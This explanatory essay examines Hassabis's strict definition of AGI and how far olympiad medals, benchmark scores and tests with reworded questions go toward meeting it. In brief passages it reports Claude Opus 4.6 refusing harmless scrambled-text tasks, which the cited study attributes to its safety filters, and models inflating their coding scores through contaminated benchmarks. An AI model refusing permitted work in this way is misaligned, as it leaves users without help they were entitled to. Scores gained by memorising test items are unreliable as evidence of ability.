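# AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, and why benchmark success can fall short of it

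## What the definition asks for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with mental abilities as broad as a person's, rather than one that only plays chess or only translates text. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad and how good those abilities must be. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, holds one of the strictest positions. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He said this includes the highest levels of human creativity, such as the work of the most admired scientists and artists.

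Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive at the time. In August 2026 he left that post and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Pichai and Hassabis confirmed both new titles in their messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In late October, Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gave him the same titles and reported his forecast of AGI within two to three years.

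### What is on the list

At Davos, Hassabis explained what "all" includes. In mathematics, a system must come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, which he considers much harder than solving an equation or proving a conjecture. In physics, it must be able to produce a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity. He applied the same standard to AlphaFold, his own laboratory's best-known success, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that people had already posed. In art, a system must make something nobody has seen or heard before, as Picasso and Mozart did, rather than a pastiche of existing styles. AI systems have recently solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Hassabis welcomed but described as still far from true invention.

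Other items are things that almost everybody does, such as learning and long-term planning. Hassabis called learning nearly a defining feature of AGI, since for him "general" means able to learn new knowledge in any domain. His example of long-term planning was a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. In New Delhi the following month he added consistency, as Sharma reported in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong if the question is worded in a certain way, whereas human experts do not typically fail at simpler versions of problems they have mastered. Hassabis called such systems "jagged intelligences", meaning that they are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier.

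The last item is physical skill, the control of the body that elite athletes show. It fits the definition least well. Hassabis introduced it as an addition, and a person can lose most of their physical ability without anyone doubting their general intelligence. Little of what follows depends on it.

The list combines two different requirements. The first is that the system must not fail at things ordinary people manage, such as learning a job, planning some years ahead, or solving the easy version of a problem after solving the hard one. The second is that it must be able to do what perhaps a handful of people in a century have done. A system could in principle meet either requirement without the other. For example, a program might never make a silly mistake but also never have an original idea, while another might discover a new law of physics and then miscount the chairs in a photograph.

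### Models and their tests

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models or are built around one. A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. These are random at the start of training, so the first predictions are worthless. Developers then run enormous amounts of text through the model, and after each prediction an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the real next fragment more probable. Later, they train the model further on examples of good answers, human judgements of which answer is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

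After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. In New Delhi, Hassabis described this as "frozen". What a user types goes into the context window, the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. A fact in the window can affect the answer but doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation starts without it unless an outside store supplies the earlier notes. When Kantrowitz told Hassabis that the models have "goldfish brain", Hassabis did not dispute it. He said that having a user's data in the window is not enough, that he wants a method that changes the model itself over time, and that this problem remains open.

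A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another or with people. A high score can mislead for at least two reasons, both given in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human abilities. The first is contamination, which occurs when the training data includes the test questions or close copies of them, so the model may have little left to work out. The second is a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. If a system can pass a "reasoning" test by recognising familiar patterns, passing is weak evidence that it can reason. A benchmark also becomes less useful once the best systems score close to the maximum, because it no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation.

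A modern AI product is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and passes its actions to the task. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product rather than the model alone. They acknowledge the awkward result that the same model then gets credit for more or less intelligence depending on its harness. Hassabis's definition uses the word "system", so it presumably includes the harness.

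### Where the term came from

The term AGI has a less tidy history than Hassabis suggested when he told Kantrowitz that it has always had a scientific definition. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud was the first to use it, in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security. He applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for a human mind in practically any operation that needs one. The people who later made the term popular had never heard of his paper.

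Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book. In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Legg recalled that he had meant it as the name of a field. Programs of the time did one task, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and he wanted a label for the older ambition of building a machine that could do many different things. People online then began to ask when AGI would arrive, treating it as a thing rather than a field, though it had no agreed definition. Legg conceded that he perhaps should have supplied one. The book loosely described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve problems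 they did not know about when they were built.

In 2023 DeepMind researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a framework meant to replace a single threshold for AGI with a scale. It rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the framework classed the leading language models as "Emerging AGI", its first level, and that no one had yet released a system at "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. In September 2026 Hassabis, Legg and Google's James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The three directors also wrote that today's systems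 still fail at some basic tasks and that they expect those gaps to close soon.

The strict standard has a reasonable history behind it, but it is one of several definitions with the same origins. Gubrud's wording includes a machine that can replace a person in an operation, which points towards a rival family of definitions based on economic value. The best known is OpenAI's, quoted in *google just rewrote the rules for agi* as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition says "most", a system could meet it while permanently lacking some abilities, provided those abilities were needed only for work that few people pay for. The blog Zbigatron similarly objects that economic definitions leave out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence where these have no direct market value, as well as machines that could do valuable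 work but that laws or ethical objections keep out of use.

Legg also objects to an economic test that counts a system as AGI if it can turn $100,000 into a million. A narrow trading program might pass and be incapable of anything else, while a great many people, whose general intelligence is not in doubt, would fail. This objection seems right for that particular test but is weaker against OpenAI's definition, since "most economically valuable work" covers an enormous variety of jobs that no trading program could do. The economic definition also has the advantage of tracking consequences. If machines took over most paid work but still could not found a new school of painting, they would not be AGI by the strict standard, even though people looking for jobs would still be affected.

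Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI under-defined and wished everyone could agree that the world had already passed it and was heading for superintelligence. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term for commercial gain. Altman is right that the term has been poorly defined. Legg says that nobody fixed its meaning early on, and he finds that people with very different forecasts often turn out to be using different definitions. But it does not follow that the world has passed AGI. A vague term needs a stated definition, and Hassabis has given one. His laboratory, DeepMind, is also an interested party. Aguilera Briones observes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate definitions that suit their own plans, but adds that this does not make the definitions false.

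### Which human is the yardstick

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which humans are used for comparison, and there are at least four answers. Legg uses two. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He sets the bar there because a much higher one would exclude a lot of people. His "full AGI" covers everything human cognition can achieve, including new physics and great symphonies, and Hassabis uses the same standard. Between these two, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the reference in *A Definition of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues describe, among other patterns, a system that scores at the 99th percentile of a large human sample in each of ten mental faculties.

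Suppose researchers test a system against such a sample. It beats 99.5% of the people in eight of the ten faculties, but only 60% in the other two, which are learning and the group of abilities that includes planning. It has never produced a theory or a work of art that experts regard as a real departure from earlier work. Its engineers later improve the two weak faculties until it beats 99.5% of the people in those as well.

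| Yardstick | Who uses it | The system before repair | The system after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Legg, for minimal AGI | Passes | Passes |
| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails, if such an adult usually beats more than 60% of the sample at learning or planning | Passes |
| 99th percentile in everything | Burnell and colleagues | Fails in two faculties | Passes |
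| Best that any human has done | Hassabis; Legg, for full AGI | Fails | The scores cannot decide |

In the bottom right-hand cell, two people may agree about every measurement but disagree about whether the repaired system is AGI or whether this is still unknown. They cannot resolve this from the scores because a sample of ordinary people contains almost no one from the extreme top of human ability. If a gift occurs in one person in ten million, a sample of ten thousand has about one chance in a thousand of including anyone who has it. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample would capture the full scope of human ability. They consider a stronger test, in which the system must equal the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

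Even the lowest standard, beating the median person in all ten faculties, is higher than it looks, because few people would meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one (½ to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the figure, but only to one in eleven if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve. A rule that disqualified a machine for being below the median in one faculty would therefore also disqualify most people.

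Aguilera Briones notes that a definition can leave unstated which tasks count and what access and effort the test allows, as well as which human is the comparison. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under a definition based purely on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on a profile of mental abilities, or under François Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. He left the economic verdict open because he lacked evidence about jobs. He was the only scorer and used published material from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. His finding that the answer depends on the definition is harder to dismiss. The claim also covers only "many" cognitive tasks, which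 is far short of all of them.

### The logic of "all"

The strict standard requires a system to match or exceed the best human performance on every cognitive task. The claim that a system meets this standard is easy to refute, since one task on which it lastingly falls short is enough. It is very hard to prove, because a system that has succeeded on a thousand tasks may still fail on the next.

Legg has suggested a way to test for a full range of abilities, though he sets a lower bar, requiring only what people can typically do. Testers first give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know typical human performance. Failing any of them disqualifies the system. If it passes, a team spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If the team finds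 no such task, Legg would say that AGI has been achieved for most practical purposes.

If a system passes all *n* tasks drawn at random from a collection, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on that collection is below about 3/*n*. Passing 3,000 out of 3,000 tasks therefore puts the rate below about one in a thousand. But this guarantee covers only tasks drawn in the same way from the same collection, and the worry about jagged systems is that they will fail on tasks nobody thought to include. The adversarial search therefore matters more, and its result depends heavily on how imaginative the searchers are.

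The word "lastingly" also needs care. Burnell and colleagues note that a system can get very different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. People make slips too. A single wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of a missing ability, and a critic should show that the failure recurs, that it survives reasonable changes in wording, and that people under the same conditions seldom fail in the same way. Even then, the failure shows only that this model is not AGI, not whether next year's model will be. Both optimists and sceptics tend to forget this when they argue from a list of embarrassing mistakes.

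Evidence about the ceiling works in nearly the opposite way from evidence about the floor. One unmistakable success, such as a theory as new and as well confirmed as general relativity, would be strong evidence that a system can reach the ceiling. Failure to produce such a theory is much weaker evidence that it can't, since almost every physicist has also failed to produce one. Hassabis's definition is about what a system *can* do, and for feats this rare it is hard to say how many attempts, over how many years, would justify concluding that it cannot.

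Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their scheme's ten faculties because they would find it hard to evaluate objectively. They explain that people usually call an output creative if it is both novel and of high quality, and that judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field. They propose to test related abilities instead, such as cognitive flexibility. This is sensible for a test battery, but it means a system could score at the top of DeepMind's own scheme without anyone having checked the abilities that Hassabis puts first.

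### Objections

One objection to this standard is that no human meets it, which is odd if AGI means human-level intelligence. As far as anyone knows, Einstein and Mozart could not have done each other's work. Hassabis replies that what he calls the human brain architecture has produced both relativity and cubism, in different people, so a machine said to match human intelligence should have a design capable of the same range. Legg similarly argues that a system with the full range of abilities would show that its builders had found everything needed for extraordinary ones, which a system with only typical abilities would not.

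This is a good reply, but it supports a slightly different standard from the one Hassabis states. A single brain does not become both Einstein and Mozart. Different genes and different lives produce one or the other, and nearly always neither. The fair analogue would be a single machine design that developers could train into a great physicist in one copy and a great composer in another. Hassabis asks for a system that can "potentially" do these things across all the domains, which leaves open whether separately trained copies count. If they do, the standard matches what the human species has done, but if one copy must have every talent, the standard exceeds what any brain has done and the appeal to brain architecture no longer justifies it. In either case, the objection succeeds against using the strict standard to test whether something has general intelligence at all, because people plainly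 have it. The standard can still describe a later milestone, the point at which machines have matched the whole human range.

Kantrowitz raised a different worry, that a system able to do everything on the list would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done each of these things. Einstein and Feynman, for example, came up with new theories, which is rare but possible for a human brain. He keeps "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions or plugging itself into weather satellites. He is right about each ability taken separately, but no human has all of them. His answer also leaves out that current systems are already well beyond people in some respects; Legg mentions that they handle something like 150 languages. If their abilities keep growing unevenly, then by the time systems gain the last human ability,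 their other abilities will be far above human level. On that assumption, most people would consider the first machine to meet the strict standard a superintelligence, so Kantrowitz may well be right about that machine, even though the definition doesn't require superintelligence. A lower standard would therefore work better as an early warning.

The remaining objection is that whenever a machine succeeds at something, critics decide that it never required intelligence. Aguilera Briones recalls a related dispute from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. He expects such disputes to continue whatever the evidence, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise.

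The charge of moving the goalposts is weak against Hassabis. A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, quotes an earlier interview in which he already asked for consistency across all cognitive tasks, and for a system that could invent the game of Go or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. He said then that inventing hypotheses had always been one of his benchmarks. Because he named these targets before machines won mathematics medals, he is not changing his standard when he declines to accept the medals as sufficient. Giving up a test can also be reasonable if a system gets a top score but cannot do what the test was supposed to measure.

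The strict standard has no rule for when to stop testing. By contrast, Legg's adversarial search ends after a few months, and the system passes if the team has found no failures. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the nearest thing Hassabis has offered, an "Einstein test" that concerns only physics. He has not said what result would satisfy him in music, painting, career planning or anything else that "all" includes, so a defender of the definition can always keep looking for one more failure.

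## Olympiad medals and exam scores

The best-known successes of AI systems on human exams come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, with up to six from each country. Contestants sit two exams of three problems each, with four and a half hours for each exam. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and requires a full proof, so a correct answer with a gap in the argument loses marks. In most years, fewer than one in ten contestants win gold.

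### The gold-level scores of 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal. Human experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini worked directly from the official wording and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five problems within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 points. The model explored several possible solutions in parallel before giving an answer. Its developers had trained it further on theorem-proving data, put general hints about IMO problems into its instructions, and given it access to a collection of good math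 solutions. If it could consult that collection during the test, it had help that contestants don't get.

OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. According to the newsletter The Sizzle, OpenAI had reportedly declined to join the official process for AI companies, so its 35 points came from markers it had picked. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6. Dawn (2025) reported that five human contestants scored 42 that year.

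Google's score was better supported. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points in a statement that Google published, and the organisers confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct. The organisers did not examine the system or how Google ran it.

Some people close to the contest objected even to the word "official". IMO markers are called coordinators. One of them, who blogs as vEnhance, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that they work from a marking scheme fixed before the exam. The forum post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes a much looser process for the AI entries, in which company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and asks for controlled tests under public conditions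 set by someone outside the companies.

These complaints give more reason to doubt the label than the score. Both companies published their proofs, and forum readers who went through several of them found the arguments valid. But outsiders had no way to check how many attempts preceded each proof, how much computation it took or what instructions the model had.

### The perfect scores of 2026

The next contest took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July 2026. Within a week, two Chinese companies claimed full marks, Huawei for its Celia system and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) for dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned the full 42 points, and the gold boundary was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

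Both companies received the problems after the pupils had finished and had to return solutions by a deadline, according to the agency report in NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned all human help during the test. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the ban covered choosing among several solutions the system had produced, and that neither company had published enough detail for outsiders to compare computing power or numbers of attempts.

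Neither entry was a general-purpose model working alone. 钟 (2026) reports in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei used an agent built for competitions, which could call symbolic algebra and geometric drawing software. Xiaohongshu put a special branch of its model inside a harness that wrote proofs, evaluated them with tools and improved them over repeated rounds. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) notes that the model the company released to the public is therefore not the one that earned the perfect score.

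Xiaohongshu describes its result as officially certified, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that only these two systems went through the organisers' grading. The International Mathematical Olympiad (2026) posted half a dozen news items between mid-May and late July, none of them about AI results. The evidence for certification is therefore mainly the companies' own statements, with no named official vouching for them as one did for Google in 2025.

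Other systems probably reached a similar level. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other systems and reported 42 points for each, although AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. One of the four was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, from the coding software company Cline, reports a separate test in which Kimi K3 scored only 35. The gap may come from the harness, luck or a lenient marker, and is a reason to treat both scores as approximate. Cline also reports a best score of 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, one point above the gold boundary, at a cost of 12 cents. If that is roughly right, gold-level performance went from unreleased research models to something almost anyone can afford in one year.

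### One problem in outline

Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO was among the easier ones. All six members of the British team got full marks on it, but together they earned eight out of 42 points on Problem 3. The wording below is simplified from Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), and the proof follows his.

A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers, all greater than 1. A move takes two numbers greater than 1 and replaces them with (i) their greatest common divisor and (ii) their least common multiple divided by that divisor. Moves continue for as long as possible. Contestants must prove that exactly one number greater than 1 always remains at the end, and that its value does not depend on the moves chosen.

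For example, a board with only the numbers 4, 16 and 9 ends at 36 by either of two routes. Starting with 4 and 16 gives 4 and 4, then 4 and 1, and combining the remaining 4 with 9 gives 1 and 36. Starting with 4 and 9 gives 1 and 36, and combining that 36 with 16 gives 4 and 36, then 4 and 9, then 1 and 36.

Each move on a pair of numbers *m* and *n* has one of two effects. If their greatest common divisor is 1, the move produces a new 1, which stays on the board permanently. If the divisor is larger than 1, the product of all the numbers on the board gets smaller. The board has room for only 2026 ones, and a positive whole number cannot shrink forever, so the process must stop. Every move leaves at least one number above 1, and two such numbers would allow another move, so exactly one number above 1 remains at the end.

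The second part can be proved by counting how many times a given prime, say 2, divides each number. If it divides the two chosen numbers *x* and *y* times, with *x* no larger than *y*, the counts after the move are *x* and *y* − *x*. These have the same greatest common divisor as *x* and *y*, a fact known since Euclid, so the greatest common divisor of all the counts on the board never changes. At the end, it must equal the count for the one number left. The same holds for every prime, so the starting numbers determine the final one. For 4, 16 and 9, the counts for 2 are 2, 4 and 0, and those for 3 are 0, 0 and 2. Both sets have greatest common divisor 2, so the final number is 2² × 3² = 36.

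Solving this problem takes insight, because nothing in the question suggests looking at the exponents of primes. But contestants are given a precise statement and know that it is true. The organisers already have a proof short enough for a strong pupil to find in an hour or two, and a marker can check any attempt line by line. Problem 4 of the same year doesn't give the result, and instead asks for which angles one player can force a win, but a definite answer exists and the markers know it.

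Giancarlo Kerg of Luxembourg came up with the blackboard game and saw that its outcome was worth a theorem. Nobody asked the contestants to do this kind of work, which Hassabis thinks separates great scientists from good ones, according to Observer (2026). An olympiad also cannot test whether a system keeps what it learned last month, carries out a plan over several years or composes music.

An olympiad result is also weak evidence of consistency, since it covers only six problems and Legg's proposed test has thousands of tasks. Even on olympiad problems alone, a system that fails 39% of the time would solve all six about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score does not rule out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence. The agreement between several systems makes such a high rate less likely.

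### How quickly hard exams wear out

Mathematicians have written much harder tests than the IMO for AI systems. One is FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

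The two percentages come from different versions of the test. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the original 5% may have been slightly too low. But these errors cannot explain most of the rise, because a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the original Tier 4 even if 42% of its problems had been impossible to get right.

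Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many academic subjects, have approached the maximum more slowly. The best score on its text-only questions has risen from 13.4% to 61.4%, so the exam is still somewhat useful for comparing systems.

Within fourteen months of mid-2025, systems had improved enough on Tier 4 problems that failure on them was no longer a reason to think AGI was far away. The speed of this progress also weakens the common inference that success on such exams means AGI is close. Like the olympiad, these exams use questions that someone else has chosen and that have accepted answers, so a system can master one after another without being tested on the rest of Hassabis's list.

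### Leaked questions and faulty tests

A high score on a coding benchmark can mean less than it seems to. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A system receives a description of the bug and the program's code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fixed program passes automated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

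In the audit, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose those 138 because models often failed them, so the fault rate in the other 362 may well be much lower.

The two defects make each other worse. Suppose a test accepts a repair only if it uses a function name that the description never mentions. A skilled programmer who picks another name fails, while a model that has memorized the original repair passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming, which is a failure of construct validity.

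New contest problems largely avoid this difficulty, so olympiad results are stronger evidence than most benchmark scores. Nobody could have trained a model on the published solutions to the 2026 problems before the exams. The training data may still contain a similar problem, as one forum reader suspected when Google's 2025 system solved Problem 1 unusually neatly. But human contestants also practise on thousands of old problems, and people don't usually conclude that gold medallists cannot reason. Writing complete proofs for six unfamiliar problems requires a system to choose methods, connect many steps and avoid errors, which should count as at least some mathematical reasoning.

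The ability also seems to extend beyond one contest. OpenAI attributed its 2025 result to general-purpose training methods rather than task-specific techniques. Two months later, a version of Gemini reached gold level at the world finals of a university programming contest, according to Lin and Cheng's *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025). Programming contests also have precise questions and checkable answers, so this is transfer only to a closely related field.

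Epoch AI's *we didnt learn much from the imo* argues that the 2025 medals mostly confirmed what careful observers already expected. Gemini Deep Think had already done well on the United States olympiad, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the IMO, did reasonably well on the IMO problems when given four attempts at each. This is a good argument against treating the medals as a sudden leap, but it gives no reason to doubt the systems' reasoning, and the 2026 systems solved the hardest problems as well.

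## Failures on simple and reworded questions

Sharma quotes Hassabis as saying that medal-winning systems still fail elementary mathematics "if you pose the question in a certain way". This claim needs a controlled test, because a model may fail a question only because it is hard. Researchers therefore change something in a problem that should not affect its difficulty and compare accuracy on the two versions.

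In an invented example, Ana picks 30 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, so she has 90. A tester can change the name, swap in new numbers that need the same method, rephrase the sentences, or add that five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than the rest. The answer is still 90 with that last detail. A model that answers 85 has subtracted the five merely because it appeared in the problem.

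### Reworded mathematics problems

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. They generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added one clause that looked relevant but wasn't. They took the results as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

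A retest has cast doubt on the result for names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test on 20 of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 questions are 50 versions each of only 100 problems, and versions of the same problem tend to be easy or hard together, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated questions would. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even for a model that understands the problem. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats that Długosz and colleagues tried. They did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

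The effect of those clauses looks better established. The extra length could itself cause mistakes, but *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that harmless padding without digits changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) show a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tried to use irrelevant sentences with numbers in its solution, much as in the apple example.

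Stronger models mostly no longer fail when a problem is reworded or includes irrelevant sentences. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used a language model to alter the same 100 problems in seven ways, which gave 4,473 tests after automatic checks. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the originals right. It scored 96.5% on paraphrases and 96.6% on problems with irrelevant sentences, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. The weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% when the problems contained irrelevant sentences. All four models in the study predate 2026.

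Golsefid found that models had a more serious weakness on questions with an impossible premise. They should have pointed out the impossibility, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7–8% of the time. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and returned a number. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because under the same instructions the models nearly always declined to answer when a problem left out essential information.

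The best evidence about leading 2026 models comes from harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school pupils. They changed the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, adding double negatives or alternating the letters of two problems, and explained the coded versions to the model. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two of the open-weight models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process scrambled text, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to its safety filters. They consider the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, although anyone copying out a long problem letter by letter would probably make some mistakes too.

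The evidence strongly supports the literal claim about elementary mathematics for weaker models, but offers little support for it for the best models of 2026. None of these experiments tested the systems that won olympiad gold. If those systems share a weakness with the models above, it is more likely a failure to check whether a question makes sense than trouble with reworded questions.

### One everyday question in detail

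In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model through Opper, a company that sells access to many of them. Eleven chose driving on the first attempt. In ten later attempts, only five chose it every time, and 33 never did. The usual reason given for walking was that it saves fuel over such a short distance and is better for the environment.

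Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. However, Wunderlich used default settings, which may give some models little time to reason. Correct answers also did not always come from correct reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro correctly recommended driving, but its explanation was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

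Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the question in *The Model Says Walk* to find out what causes the wrong answer. If the customer is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, they don't need the car, so walking is right. A model that always recommends driving would get the original question right and this one wrong, so testers need to ask both.

They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and, for comparison, asked about a trip to a coffee shop. They used seven open-weight models because these reveal the exact probability of each answer. At each distance *d* they calculated

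*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, *s* would be negative at every distance for the car wash, however near it was. Instead, all seven models followed roughly the same curve for both errands, with the car wash curve lower by a fairly constant amount:

*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) − *c*.

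The need for the car therefore counted as one consideration to weigh against the short distance. In six of the seven models, the short distance outweighed that need at 100 metres, and their answers switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, had the same kind of curve as the others but was right because its preference for walking was weaker to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Subtracting its average shift of 2.5 gives −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

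These seven models therefore probably fail because the short distance outweighs a necessary condition. Researchers cannot check this as directly in closed models, but those models' answers show a similar instability. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when it received only a short set of instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt for a commercial product, it recommended driving in 0–30% of trials. The model could reach the right answer, but whether it did depended on surrounding text unrelated to cars.

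The car wash question is only one example, and some models now answer it correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in all ten of Wunderlich's repeated trials. But in Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving.

### A class of failures

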